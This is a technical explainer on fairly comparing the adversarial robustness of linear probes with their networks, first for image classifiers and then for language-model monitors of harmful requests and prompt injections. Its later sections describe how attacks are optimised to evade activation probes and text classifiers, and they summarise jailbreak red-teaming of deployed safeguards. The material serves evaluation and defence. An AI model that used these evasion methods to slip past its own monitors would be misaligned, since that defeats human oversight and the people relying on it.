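A probe trained on clean images may have missed a robust solution. *Initialization Matters for Adversarial Transfer Learning* (Hua, Gu and colleagues, 2024) tested this by training linear probes on images altered to fool the complete classifier, including the probe. On ordinary pretrained networks, these probes still had less than 5% accuracy under a ten-step PGD attack at 8/255, for both CIFAR-10 and Caltech-256, a dataset of everyday objects. CLIP was no more robust than the ordinary ImageNet networks, despite being trained on far more images. These probes read the final features, where the limit on robustness is lowest, so the result doesn't show how robust an adversarially trained probe could be at an earlier layer.

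On an adversarially trained network, a linear probe did much better and sometimes beat full fine-tuning, which retrains every layer. The next table compares the two methods on a Swin Transformer, another type of image network. Both were trained on attacked images and tested with AutoAttack.

| Task | Budget | Linear probe | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 26.6% | 54.9% |
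| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 18.4% | 31.8% |
| Caltech-256 | 4/255 | 65.7% | 62.6% |
| CUB-200 (birds) | 4/255 | 40.4% | 49.7% |
| Stanford Dogs | 4/255 | 73.5% | 42.5% |
| Stanford Dogs | 8/255 | 30.9% | 20.1% |

These results show when it is better to leave robust features unchanged than to fine-tune them. They don't show a probe beating the network it reads, because full fine-tuning produces a different network. On Caltech-256, Hua and colleagues attribute only 13% of the probe's robustness to its own adversarial training, and the rest to the pretrained network. That network was trained against perturbations of up to 4/255, which would explain why the probe's accuracy on Stanford Dogs falls so sharply at 8/255.

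The large advantage on Stanford Dogs may be partly due to overlap with the pretraining data. The dataset consists of ImageNet pictures, so the pretrained network had probably seen many of the test images, and retraining every layer may have erased some of what it had learned from them.

Across five datasets and 51 trained models, a linear probe's robustness relative to full fine-tuning correlated strongly (0.896) with its relative clean accuracy when both methods used ordinary training. A test on clean images, which takes little compute, can therefore help predict where an adversarially trained probe will do well. Hua and colleagues also found that starting full fine-tuning from the weights of an adversarially trained probe raised average accuracy under AutoAttack from 48.3% to 57.0%.

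The weaker PGD test overstated the probe's robustness more than the fine-tuned network's. On CIFAR-10, replacing PGD with AutoAttack at the same budget lowered the probe's accuracy by 10.7 points, from 37.3%, and the fine-tuned network's by 4.2 points, from 59.1%. The probe also lost more on CIFAR-100 and on Stanford Dogs at 8/255, where its accuracy fell by 14.6 points and the fine-tuned network's by 4.7. This bias isn't limited to undefended networks or unusual defences.

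### Self-supervised features

Many of the networks that people now probe were trained without labels, for example by matching different crops of the same picture. Like the frozen diffusion models, these networks have no class output to compare with a probe's, but their features may be more or less robust than those of a network trained with labels.

*Supplementary Material for Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision* (Çağatan, Tal and Gürsoy, 2025) describes tests of several other methods, including SimCLR, BYOL and DINO, on ImageNet classification and other tasks. The ℓ∞ attacks used budgets of 0.25 and 1, presumably in units of 1/255, since a budget of 1 on a scale from 0 to 1 would let the attacker replace the whole picture. If so, the larger budget is an eighth of the usual 8/255. Differences between methods at such small budgets reflect how quickly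 undefended features fail, and they don't show that any of the features would support a robust probe at 8/255.

The models are also hard to compare fairly. DINOv2 was trained on more than 140 million images, far more than the other models, and its smaller versions were trained to imitate the largest one. MAE, which learns by filling in hidden parts of a picture, does poorly with a linear probe, so its developers retrain some of its layers as well. Çağatan and colleagues include both models for coverage but warn against drawing definite conclusions from them.

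Probes on public networks face an additional risk because some of the attacks that Çağatan and colleagues describe need neither labels nor the probe's weights. One of them, L4A, targets the lowest layers of a pretrained network, which change least in later training, and looks for a single alteration that disrupts many images. An attacker could prepare this alteration from the public network alone and use it against every probe trained on that network. Keeping a probe's weights secret therefore gives limited protection if its features are fragile.

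## How should a fair comparison be set up and reported?

In 2019, Carlini and colleagues published a checklist for testing defences against adversarial examples, and researchers still use it. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026), for example, cites it when explaining its choice of AutoAttack. The checklist covers one classifier at a time, so comparing a probe with its network takes some extra rules, because an attack on one is weak evidence about the other's robustness.

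### The procedure

1. State which claim the experiment tests: that the probe survives attacks on the network, that it survives attacks on itself, or that no permitted input fools both. Each claim needs a different attack, and an experimenter who chooses the claim after seeing the results can simply report the highest figure.
2. Give both classifiers the same test images, labels and preprocessing, and set the same budget on the original pixels. Otherwise, a difference in accuracy may come from the inputs.
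3. Attack each classifier directly, with an attack adapted to it and with equal tuning, steps and restarts. A weaker attack on one classifier makes it look more robust.
4. Test every attacked image on both classifiers. An image made to fool the network sometimes fools the probe where the direct attack failed, and testing it takes one forward pass.
5. Count an image as robust for a classifier only if the classifier is right on the original and on every attacked version. A real attacker can use whichever attack works best on each image.
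6. If a system will use both outputs together, add a joint attack. Separate attacks may always leave one of the classifiers right, even when a single input could fool both.
7. Repeat the measurements at several budgets. At 8/255, direct attacks often reduce both accuracies to about 0%, which leaves nothing to compare.

Preprocessing can easily make the perturbation budgets unequal. Many networks subtract an average from each pixel value and divide the result by about 0.25, so a limit of 8/255 on the rescaled values is a limit of only 2/255 on the original pixels. If the code for the probe applies the limit after rescaling and the code for the network applies the same limit before, the attack on the probe can change each pixel only a quarter as much as the attack on the network.

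Equal attack effort is harder to define. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) benchmarks 102 attacks and gives each the same number of forward and backward passes, because some attacks run extra restarts or search for good settings internally. The same count works for attacks on a probe and a network. The experimenter should also try equally many settings for each, but the settings themselves can differ, since the best loss and step size for the network may work badly on the probe.

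The shared number of passes must also be high enough for both attacks to converge. Carlini and colleagues point out that few realistic attackers could run 100 steps but not 1,000. If the attack on the probe is still improving when the attack on the network has converged, the experimenter should give both more steps.

The attacks on the probe and the network should also come from the same software library. Cinà and colleagues score an attack by how close it comes to the best results of all the tested attacks combined, with 100% meaning it matches them. On CIFAR-10, the AutoPGD attack scored 90.9% in one library and 26% in another. An experimenter who used the first library on the network and the second on the probe could measure a large difference in robustness where none exists.

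Step 5 combines the attacks image by image, so each classifier gets a single figure. Scoring each attack separately could show classifier A to be more robust against one attack and classifier B against another, a result that Carlini and colleagues call not useful. Probes and networks tend to give this result because attacks on one usually fail against the other.

The experimenter can compare how far away the nearest errors are by finding the smallest budget at which the attack succeeds on each image. Carlini and colleagues suggest using a binary search to find it. If the budgets are whole-number multiples of 1/255, up to 8/255, this takes at most four attacks per image instead of the eight needed to try every budget.

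### An example with 200 images

All the numbers in this example are invented. An experimenter tests a probe on a middle layer of an ordinary network, using 200 images and a budget of 8/255.

| Images | Probe right | Share of 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 160 | 80% |
| After attacks on the network | 150 | 75% |
| After attacks on the probe | 20 | 10% |
| After all attacks combined | 14 | 7% |

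The experimenter should report the probe's robust accuracy as at most 7%. The 75% figure is correct for the narrower claim that the probe stays accurate under attacks on the network, if the experimenter labels it that way.

The last two rows differ because six images survived the direct attack on the probe but failed under at least one other attack. This suggests the direct attack is too weak, so the experimenter should strengthen it before publishing the 7% figure.

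A paper should also state the denominator, because some papers count only images that the classifier gets right without an attack. Here, that would give 14 out of 160, or about 9%.

### Unequal accuracy on clean images

*Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) calls it standard practice to report clean accuracy alongside robust accuracy. When a probe and its network differ in clean accuracy, the choice of images can determine which one looks more robust.

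Suppose the network in the example gets 186 of the 200 unaltered images right, and the probe is also right on 152 of those. The network gets none right under the attack built against it at 8/255, so the experimenter repeats the comparison at 1/255, where both classifiers keep some accuracy.

| Robust after all attacks at 1/255 | Network | Probe |
|---|---|---|
| Out of all 200 images | 90 (45.0%) | 84 (42.0%) |
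| Out of the 152 that both get right unaltered | 74 (48.7%) | 82 (53.9%) |

Over the full set of images, the network is more accurate under attack because it still correctly classifies 16 images that the probe gets wrong even without an attack. The probe is more accurate under attack on the images that both classify correctly without one. A report should include both rows. Someone who wants to replace the network with the probe needs the first, which gives the share of correct answers under attack. The second is better for studying whether the probe's errors lie further from the original images, although it covers only images that are fairly easy for both.

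Dividing each classifier's robust accuracy by its own clean accuracy doesn't make the comparison fair, because the two ratios describe different sets of images. The area under the curve of accuracy against budget has a similar weakness. Cinà and colleagues note that this area depends on the accuracy at a budget of zero, so it can't fairly rank models with different clean accuracies.

### Easier tasks

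A probe may also look more robust because its task is easier. For example, CIFAR-10 has six animal classes and four vehicle classes. If the probe only has to tell animals from vehicles, an attack that changes "cat" to "dog" counts against the network but not against the probe.

The experimenter can give the network the same task as the probe by comparing the network's highest animal score with its highest vehicle score. The experimenter must then design the attack on the network to reverse the order of those two scores.

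Coarse tasks also need a baseline. A probe that labels every image "animal" is right on 60% of the CIFAR-10 test set, and no attack can lower that figure. Reporting accuracy for each class would reveal this, since the probe gets every vehicle wrong.

### Retraining the network's last layer

If a probe is trained on attacked images and the network only on ordinary ones, a difference in their robustness could come from either the layer the probe reads or the training data. Carlini and colleagues recommend testing a defence with some of its components removed, to see which ones matter. For a probe, a suitable control is to retrain the network's own last layer in the same way as the probe.

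The experimenter freezes everything below the last layer and trains a new linear layer in its place. This layer should match the probe in number of training images, attack budget, number of attack steps, penalty on large weights and length of training. Each classifier trains on images altered to fool it.

Suppose this training raises the probe's robust accuracy at 1/255 from 42% to 56%. The probe appears to be 11 points ahead of the original network, which scored 45%. If the retrained last layer reaches 58%, the probe is 2 points behind it, and the training data explain the probe's apparent lead. If the retrained last layer stays at 45%, the lead probably comes from the features at the probe's layer.

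The experimenter should also retrain the last layer on unaltered images, because Shafahi and colleagues found that retraining alone can change robustness slightly. The final test should include attacks not used in training. Carlini and colleagues warn that a classifier may overfit to the attack it was trained on, for example by masking its gradients.

If the probe's frozen network was adversarially trained, the probe should be compared with that same network. Hua and colleagues traced most of the robustness of their adversarially trained probes to the pretrained network, so a comparison with an ordinary network would mainly measure the benefit of adversarial pretraining.

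### How many images are enough

A robustness figure from a sample of images will differ somewhat from the figure for all images. For a measured accuracy p on n images, the usual 95% margin of error is

1.96 · √( p(1 − p) / n )

At 50% accuracy, the 95% margin of error is about ±8.7 percentage points for 128 images, ±3.1 for 1,024 and ±1.0 for 10,000. Halving the margin takes four times as many images.

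The formula is unreliable for small samples and for accuracies near 0%, which are common under direct attack. If a classifier gets none of 200 images right, the formula gives a margin of zero, as if the experimenter had tested every possible image. Its intervals are too narrow even in more ordinary cases. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) simulated tests with 100 items and found that the usual 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time.

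They recommend either a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, which *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) uses because many of its rates are close to zero. With z = 1.96, the Wilson interval is

[ p + z²/(2n) ± z · √( p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²) ) ] / (1 + z²/n)

For the probe's 14 out of 200, this gives 4.2% to 11.4%. For the network's 0 out of 200, it gives 0% to 1.9%.

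These intervals account only for sampling error in the choice of images. The attack may also have missed some adversarial images, so the probe's true robust accuracy could easily be below 4.2%.

The sample size is the number of original images, however many times the experimenter attacks each one. Targeting all nine wrong classes on 128 images takes 1,152 attacks, but the sample size is still 128. Similarly, Bowyer and colleagues found that when exam questions come in related groups, confidence intervals that treat the questions as independent don't reach their stated level.

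### Comparing the two classifiers on the same images

Because the probe and network face the same images, the experimenter can compare them image by image. Some images are hard for both classifiers, and a paired comparison removes that shared difficulty from the noise. The experimenter needs four counts, which for the 1/255 test might be:

| | Network robust | Network not robust |
|---|---|---|
| Probe robust | 50 | 34 |
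| Probe not robust | 40 | 76 |

Only the 74 images on which the classifiers differ can show which is more robust. If neither were, those images should split about evenly. McNemar's test, which *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) describes as the standard test for comparing classifiers on paired data, measures how uneven the split is:

(34 − 40)² / (34 + 40) ≈ 0.49

The result would have to exceed 3.84 to be significant at the 5% level. On the 152 images that both get right when unaltered, the same test gives about 1.14 if the split is 32 to 24. The experiment therefore doesn't establish either ranking.

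An interval for the difference is more informative than a test of whether a difference exists. In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) used simulations to compare many methods for AI evaluations with up to 100 items. For paired yes-or-no results, he recommends the Bonett–Price interval and the mid-p variant of McNemar's test. He advises against bootstrap intervals, which are computed by repeatedly resampling the data. On paired yes-or-no results, none of the bootstrap methods reached its stated confidence level, even with 100 items.

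The Bonett–Price method adds 1 to each of the two counts of disagreement and 2 to the number of images, then applies the usual formula. Here it gives an interval from 11.4 points in the network's favour to 5.5 points in the probe's. If the true difference is 3 points and the classifiers disagree this often, the experimenter would need about 3,200 images for an 80% chance of detecting it.

A weak attack can produce a statistically significant result. At 8/255, the probe survives on 14 images and the network on none, so all 14 disagreements favour the probe. A split at least this uneven would occur by chance about once in 8,000 times. But if the attack on the probe missed errors on all 14 images, the two classifiers are equally fragile on this sample, and no statistical test on these counts could detect the missed errors.

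All these calculations also take the frozen network as given. To make a claim about probes in general, the experimenter has to repeat the comparison on several networks, because testing thousands of images on one network still gives a sample of only one network.

### Repeated runs for random classifiers

Counting an image as broken after any error is too harsh for a classifier that adds random noise, because more tests make a chance error more likely. If a probe with this noise classifies an unaltered image correctly 95% of the time, the probability that it does so 20 times in a row is only 0.95^20, or about 36%.

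Whether those chance errors should count depends on the threat model. In *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) consider an attacker who can submit the same image repeatedly and needs only one error. If the classifier is right with probability p on each attempt, it is right on all N attempts with probability p^N, so randomness is a weakness against this attacker.

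If the attacker gets only one attempt, the experimenter should measure average accuracy instead. For each original image, this takes three steps:

1. Run the classifier many times on each attacked version.
2. Choose the version with the lowest accuracy.
3. Run the classifier on that version again with new noise, and report the new accuracy.

The new runs are needed because the lowest of several noisy measurements is usually low partly by luck. As in the re-test of the probe-based defence, the experimenter should also attack images that the classifier initially misclassified.

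Averaging over runs doesn't remove the uncertainty from a small sample of images. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* reports 11.3% on CIFAR-10, the mean of ten runs on 100 test images, with a standard deviation of 2.5 points. If every run used the same 100 images, that spread reflects only the randomness of the defence and the attack. The Wilson interval for 11.3% of 100 images is about 6% to 19%.

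Another option is to fix the noise, so the experimenter can use the ordinary scoring rule. Lucas and colleagues did this for three random defences, including DiffPure, which uses a diffusion model to clean images before classifying them. Under AutoPGD, DiffPure was 67% accurate with fixed noise, 83% accurate when it alternated between two noise patterns and 88% accurate with new noise each time. Two known patterns should add little protection, because an attacker can average the gradients over both. Much of the rise from 67% to 83% may therefore have occurred because AutoPGD handled the changing noise badly.

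### Saving and checking the attacked images

The experimenter should save every attacked image and check the results with a separate script, as Zhang and colleagues did after Fort found their budget error. The script should share no code with the attack. For each image, it should:

1. Load the original from the dataset, not from the attack's output.
2. Find the largest change to any pixel value and reject the image if it exceeds the budget.
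3. Reject the image if any value falls outside the normal colour range.
4. Run both classifiers on the image and record their answers.

Ordinary image files store colour values as whole numbers, and this rounding can undo an attack. The experimenter should either save the unrounded values or round them before checking whether the attack succeeded.

Publishing the saved images lets other researchers add their own. If a new attack breaks three more of the 14 surviving images, the probe's figure falls from 7% to 5.5%, and nobody has to repeat the earlier attacks. Carlini and colleagues also recommend releasing the exact model tested and a one-line command that runs it on an input.

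### A model results table

Carlini and colleagues prefer a short table of varied, carefully tuned attacks to a long one of similar attacks. The table below follows that approach for the invented 200-image example at 8/255. The last column counts an image as correct if at least one of the two classifiers is right. The combined figure in that column counts only images for which no attacked version fooled both classifiers.

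| Images | Network right | Probe right | At least one right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 93% | 80% | 97% |
| Attacked to fool the network | 0% | 75% | 75% |
| Attacked to fool the probe | 84% | 10% | 86% |
| Attacked to fool both | 14.5% | 15.5% | 26% |
| **All attacks combined** | **0%** | **7%** | **23.5%** |
| 95% interval for the combined figure | 0–1.9% | 4.2–11.4% | 18.2–29.8% |

The combined row gives the main results. Without the joint attack, a reader might have concluded from the last column that at least one classifier stays correct on up to 75% of images.

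If the pair serves as a tamper alarm, the table should also include a false-alarm rate. In this example, exactly one of the two classifiers is right on 42 of the 200 unaltered images, so an alarm triggered by disagreement would go off on at least 21% of them. For an alarm with an adjustable threshold, Carlini and colleagues recommend a curve showing the trade-off between false alarms and detected attacks.

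A note under the table should give the budget, the number of images and how the experimenter chose them. For each attack, it should also give the loss, step size, number of steps and restarts, software version and, if the classifier is random, the number of random draws. It should include how the experimenter chose these settings, so that readers can judge whether the probe and the network were attacked with equal effort.

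## What changes when the probe reads a language model?

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes activations for every token at each layer. A probe turns some of these activations into a single score and raises an alarm if the score exceeds a threshold. The probes in this section are used to detect harmful requests or prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in material the model was only meant to process, such as a web page or an email.

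An image probe is usually compared with its own network's answer to the same question. A language model's reply isn't a direct answer to whether a request was harmful, so the probe is usually compared with a separate classifier that reads the text. That classifier may share no layers with the model the probe reads, so the argument that a layer's best readout is at least as robust as the network doesn't apply to this comparison.

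### No small budget

A budget of 8/255 normally keeps an attacked image looking like the original, so the correct label stays the same. Text has no equivalent budget, because changing one word can reverse the meaning of a sentence, while rewriting a whole request can leave its meaning unchanged. A threat model for text therefore has to specify what the attacker may do, such as adding up to 20 tokens or rewriting the whole prompt, and the experimenter has to check that each altered input still counts as an attack.

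Prompt length alone can greatly change how many attacks a probe misses. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, tested probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. A linear probe that averaged over all the tokens missed 13.69% of short attacks and 99.13% of attacks in very long prompts, although nobody had optimised the long prompts against it. The probe they selected for further tests, which takes the highest average over any ten consecutive tokens, missed 8.58% of the short attacks and 3.03% of the long ones.

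Searching for errors is also harder. An attacker can change a pixel value slightly in the direction of the gradient, but can only replace a token with another token. The gradient is a poor predictor of the effect of such a large change, so the attacker has to run the model on many candidates and can easily miss inputs that would have worked.

In *Where Do LLMs Decide to Break the Rules?*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026) report one such failure. They used a gradient-guided search to find 20 tokens that would make a model more likely to obey prompt injections, but the model obeyed 10% of the injections with the tokens and 28% without them. An attacker could leave the tokens out, so the 10% figure reflects a failed search, and Wen and colleagues do not treat it as evidence of robustness.

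Human testers can miss attacks too. Participants in a bounty programme made 569,000 queries to test an earlier version of Anthropic's safeguards. According to *Constitutional Classifiers++*, none of them found a jailbreak that got every target question answered in about as much detail as an unprotected model would give. Experts outside the programme found universal jailbreaks, which work on most questions in a subject, but needed substantial effort and automated tools.

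### Two conditions for success

An attack on a language-model monitor usually has to evade the monitor while still getting the model to do what the monitor is meant to catch. An input that evades the probe but makes the model refuse or write nonsense fails as an attack.

*BASIS* (Qin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines separate measures for the two conditions. Suppose an experimenter tests 1,000 injections, of which the model would obey 250. The monitor flags 190 of those 250 and 710 of the other 750.

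- Recall over all injections is 900 out of 1,000, or 90%.
- Recall over the injections that the model would obey is 190 out of 250, or 76%.
- Residual attack success, the share of all injections that the model obeys and the monitor misses, is 60 out of 1,000, or 6%.
- Unnecessary blocking, the share of harmless failures that the monitor flags anyway, is 710 out of 750, or about 95%.

Qin and colleagues want to reduce the last figure, because a blocked input often contains a legitimate task that the model would have completed. They use one probe to detect an injection and another to predict whether the model will obey it, and block the input only if both raise an alarm. An attacker therefore needs to fool only one probe, so a test of the system should include a separate attack on each.

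An attack's success rate can depend heavily on which attempts are counted. Aremu, Ognev and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptively Robust LLM Monitoring via Activation Watermarking*, fine-tuned a model so that its activations align with a secret direction when its response is harmful. In one test, they generated 1,000 candidate attacks and kept the 16 that produced harmful responses and evaded four practice monitors, each with a different secret direction. Six of the 16 also evaded a fifth monitor. The success rate is 37.5% for an attacker who submits only those 16, but 0.6% if all 1,000 candidates are counted.

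Automated searches can exploit a careless definition of success. When Kramár and colleagues had a program improve their red-teaming prompts, some early runs produced prompts so long that they crashed the server. The scoring had counted a missing response as a success, so they changed the scoring to count it as a failure.

### Recall at a fixed false-positive rate

Lowering a monitor's threshold catches more attacks but raises more false alarms. Experimenters therefore often compare monitors by their recall at a fixed false-positive rate. For a rate of 5%, they set each monitor's threshold so that it flags 5% of a set of harmless inputs, then measure recall, the share of attacks it flags.

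Without matched thresholds, a monitor can look robust because it flags so many prompts, including harmless ones. One probe that Kramár and colleagues tested missed only 3.94% of their red-team prompts, while the selected probe missed 42.46%. But it also flagged 43.97% of long harmless prompts, compared with 1.23% for the selected probe. They chose each threshold to minimise a weighted error on separate data, counting false alarms on ordinary prompts ten times as much as missed attacks.

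Another common measure, AUROC, doesn't require a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless input, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A high AUROC doesn't guarantee good recall when false alarms must be rare. In one of Aremu and colleagues' tests, a probe had an AUROC of 0.87 but missed 75% of harmful responses at a 1% false-positive rate.

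The harmless inputs used to test a probe matter as much as its false-positive rate. Kale and Vishwanath (2026), in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, found that position in the conversation and text length were enough to reach an AUROC of 0.91 to 0.98 on a standard evaluation of injection probes, without any information from the model. At the default threshold, standard probes on six models flagged 41–80% of conversations with no injection and 92–98% of harmless texts formatted like an injection.

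Kale and Vishwanath then added matched harmless examples to the training data. In applications from the training data, the false-alarm rates fell to 4–27% and 3–16%. With a threshold set on normal traffic, the new probes caught a median of 95% of the attacks that had fooled the model, up from 91%. In new applications, detection depended on the model and on how they set the threshold. The same data also improved a filter that reads only text, so a fair comparison has to give both kinds of classifier the same training examples.

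Adaptive attacks and harmless prompts that look malicious test different weaknesses, and a monitor can fail on both. *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (2026) reports that adaptive attacks reduced existing detectors' recall to nearly zero, while such harmless prompts raised their false-positive rates.

### One attack, two detectors

Wen and colleagues compared a probe with a text classifier under attack. They first looked for the layer with the most influence over whether a model follows an injection. At each layer, they replaced the activations from runs in which the model would follow the injection with the average activations from runs in which it didn't. This worked best at layer 24 of Qwen3-4B's 36 layers, where it stopped the model from following the injection in about 92% of cases.

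They then trained a linear probe on layer 24 and compared it with a publicly available text classifier. The harmless examples were 100 queries written with vocabulary typical of injections. The probe had an AUROC of 0.993, compared with 0.709 for the text classifier. The probe also caught every injection in tests of five simple text disguises, none of which was found by searching for text that evades the probe.

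Finally, they optimised an addition to the injections that lowered the probe's score while the model still followed the injections. The first two rows of the table give both detectors' recall at a 5% false-positive rate. The other two rows list tests missing from the comparison.

| Injections | Probe | Text classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 1.000 | 0.625 |
| Optimised against the probe | 0.475 | 0.600 |
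| Optimised against the text classifier | – | – |
| Optimised against both | – | – |

In the second row, the text classifier has the higher recall and has lost almost none of it. But the attack targeted the probe directly and was only transferred to the text classifier, the reverse of the usual image result. Under a direct attack, the text classifier's recall could be anywhere from 0 to 0.600.

The third row is the missing measurement. The experimenter would search as hard as in the search against the probe, this time for injections that the text classifier misses and the model still obeys, and then test them on both detectors. The text classifier's weights are public, so the experimenter could use its gradients. The probe would have the better measured robustness if the text classifier's recall fell to 0.2, but the text classifier would if its recall stayed near 0.6 after a search that passed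 the usual checks. The fourth row matters if a developer wants to run the two detectors together, as Wen and colleagues suggest by calling the probe a complementary signal and not a standalone defence.

The existing figures may also be imprecise. All four are multiples of 0.025, as they would be in a test on 40 injections. With that sample size, the text classifier's decline from 0.625 to 0.600 would be a net change of one injection. The Wilson intervals for the second row would be about 33% to 63% for the probe and 45% to 74% for the text classifier, too wide to rank the two even under this one attack.

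The text classifier's low recall on plain injections is also hard to interpret, because the threshold for a 5% false-positive rate may have been set on the 100 look-alike queries. If so, it depended on only about five of them, and the text classifier would have needed a high threshold because it confuses such queries with injections. On ordinary traffic, it might catch more injections at the same false-positive rate.

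### Attacks designed for each monitor

Aremu and colleagues tested attacks against two text classifiers (LlamaGuard and Qwen3Guard) and two monitors that read activations (an ordinary probe and their own watermark). In the unaware test, an attack called AutoDAN searched only for prompts that produced harmful responses. In the aware test, it also searched for prompts that evaded a practice copy of the monitor. The table gives the share of harmful responses that each monitor missed at a 1% false-positive rate.

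| Monitor | Unaware attack | Aware attack | Higher of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| LlamaGuard | 90% | 85% | 90% |
| Qwen3Guard | 88% | 79% | 88% |
| Activation probe | 75% | 93% | 93% |
| Watermark | 68% | 37% | 68% |

The probe missed fewer harmful responses than the text classifiers under the unaware attack, but more under the aware attack. Testing only the unaware attack would have made the probe look more robust than the classifiers.

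The aware test still doesn't establish that the probe is less robust, because the practice monitors were not equally good. For the probe, the attacker practised on another probe trained independently for the same task. For both text classifiers, the attacker practised on a smaller version of Qwen3Guard. Both classifiers are public, so a real attacker could practise on exact copies, and the aware attacks on them were probably weaker than they could have been.

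Three of the four monitors missed fewer responses under the aware attack, a sign that the attack's search was weak. The higher of a monitor's two miss rates is therefore the better estimate of its weakness, even though the two attacks produced different sets of harmful responses. By that measure, the probe and the text classifiers are within five points of each other, which could easily be sampling error with only a few hundred responses. The watermark's lead over the next-best monitor shrinks from 42 points to 20.

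The watermark's advantage also depends on keeping its direction secret. Prompts that evaded a monitor with one secret direction evaded monitors with other directions only 37% of the time on average. Aremu and colleagues make no claim about attackers who can query the deployed monitor.

Few other papers report results separately for probe-aware and probe-unaware attacks. *Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot* (Mitra, 2026) does, but according to a later note in the paper, errors in the evaluation code leave its empirical results unsupported.

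### How developers tested deployed probes

Google DeepMind's work informed the probes that now monitor Gemini for cyber misuse. Kramár and colleagues compared their selected probe with a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted to classify the same requests. For the red-team prompts, they had another model rewrite known attacks and kept a prompt only if the monitored model's response was harmful.

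| Error | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged ordinary short prompts | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Flagged harmless security questions | 6.71% | 14.09% |
| Missed attacks that used existing jailbreaks | 2.41% | 8.74% |
| Missed red-team prompts | 42.46% | 20.65% |

The probe did better than the language model on existing jailbreaks and much worse on the red-team prompts. Both classifiers faced the same prompts, so neither row shows how they compare when attacks are tailored to each one. Kramár and colleagues report that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks. They argue for the probe mainly because it costs less than a ten-thousandth as much as the language model. A combined system that consulted Gemini 2.5 Flash on about 8% of prompts had a lower measured error than either classifier alone, though the error bars were wide.

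Anthropic tested its probe alone on about 7,000 exchanges from earlier red-teaming, with the threshold set to refuse 0.1% of ordinary conversations. About 1.4% of the attacks succeeded, close to the rate for a text classifier that needs much more compute. The attacks were fixed, and none were designed to fool the probe. The probe and the text classifier also made the same errors less often than two text classifiers did, and combining the probe with a text classifier worked better than using either alone. But the two may fail together much more often when an attacker targets both than they do on fixed attacks, as Carlini and Wagner found with image detectors.

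The test of Anthropic's complete system came closer to a joint attack. The probe screens every exchange and passes about 5.5% to a text classifier, and the system averages the two scores. Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours and made about 198,000 attempts against the system. They found one high-risk vulnerability, defined as an attack that gets more than five of eight target questions answered in at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

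The red-teamers found one vulnerability, a rate of 0.005 per thousand attempts, compared with 0.009 to 0.019 for three earlier systems. Because this rate rests on a single event, its 95% interval runs from about 0.0001 to 0.028, which includes all three earlier rates. The interval also treats the attempts as independent, although many came from the same people refining the same ideas. The red-teamers attacked the system as a whole, so the result doesn't show how much the probe and the text classifier each contributed. Measuring the probe's contribution would require equal red-teaming of a version without the probe.
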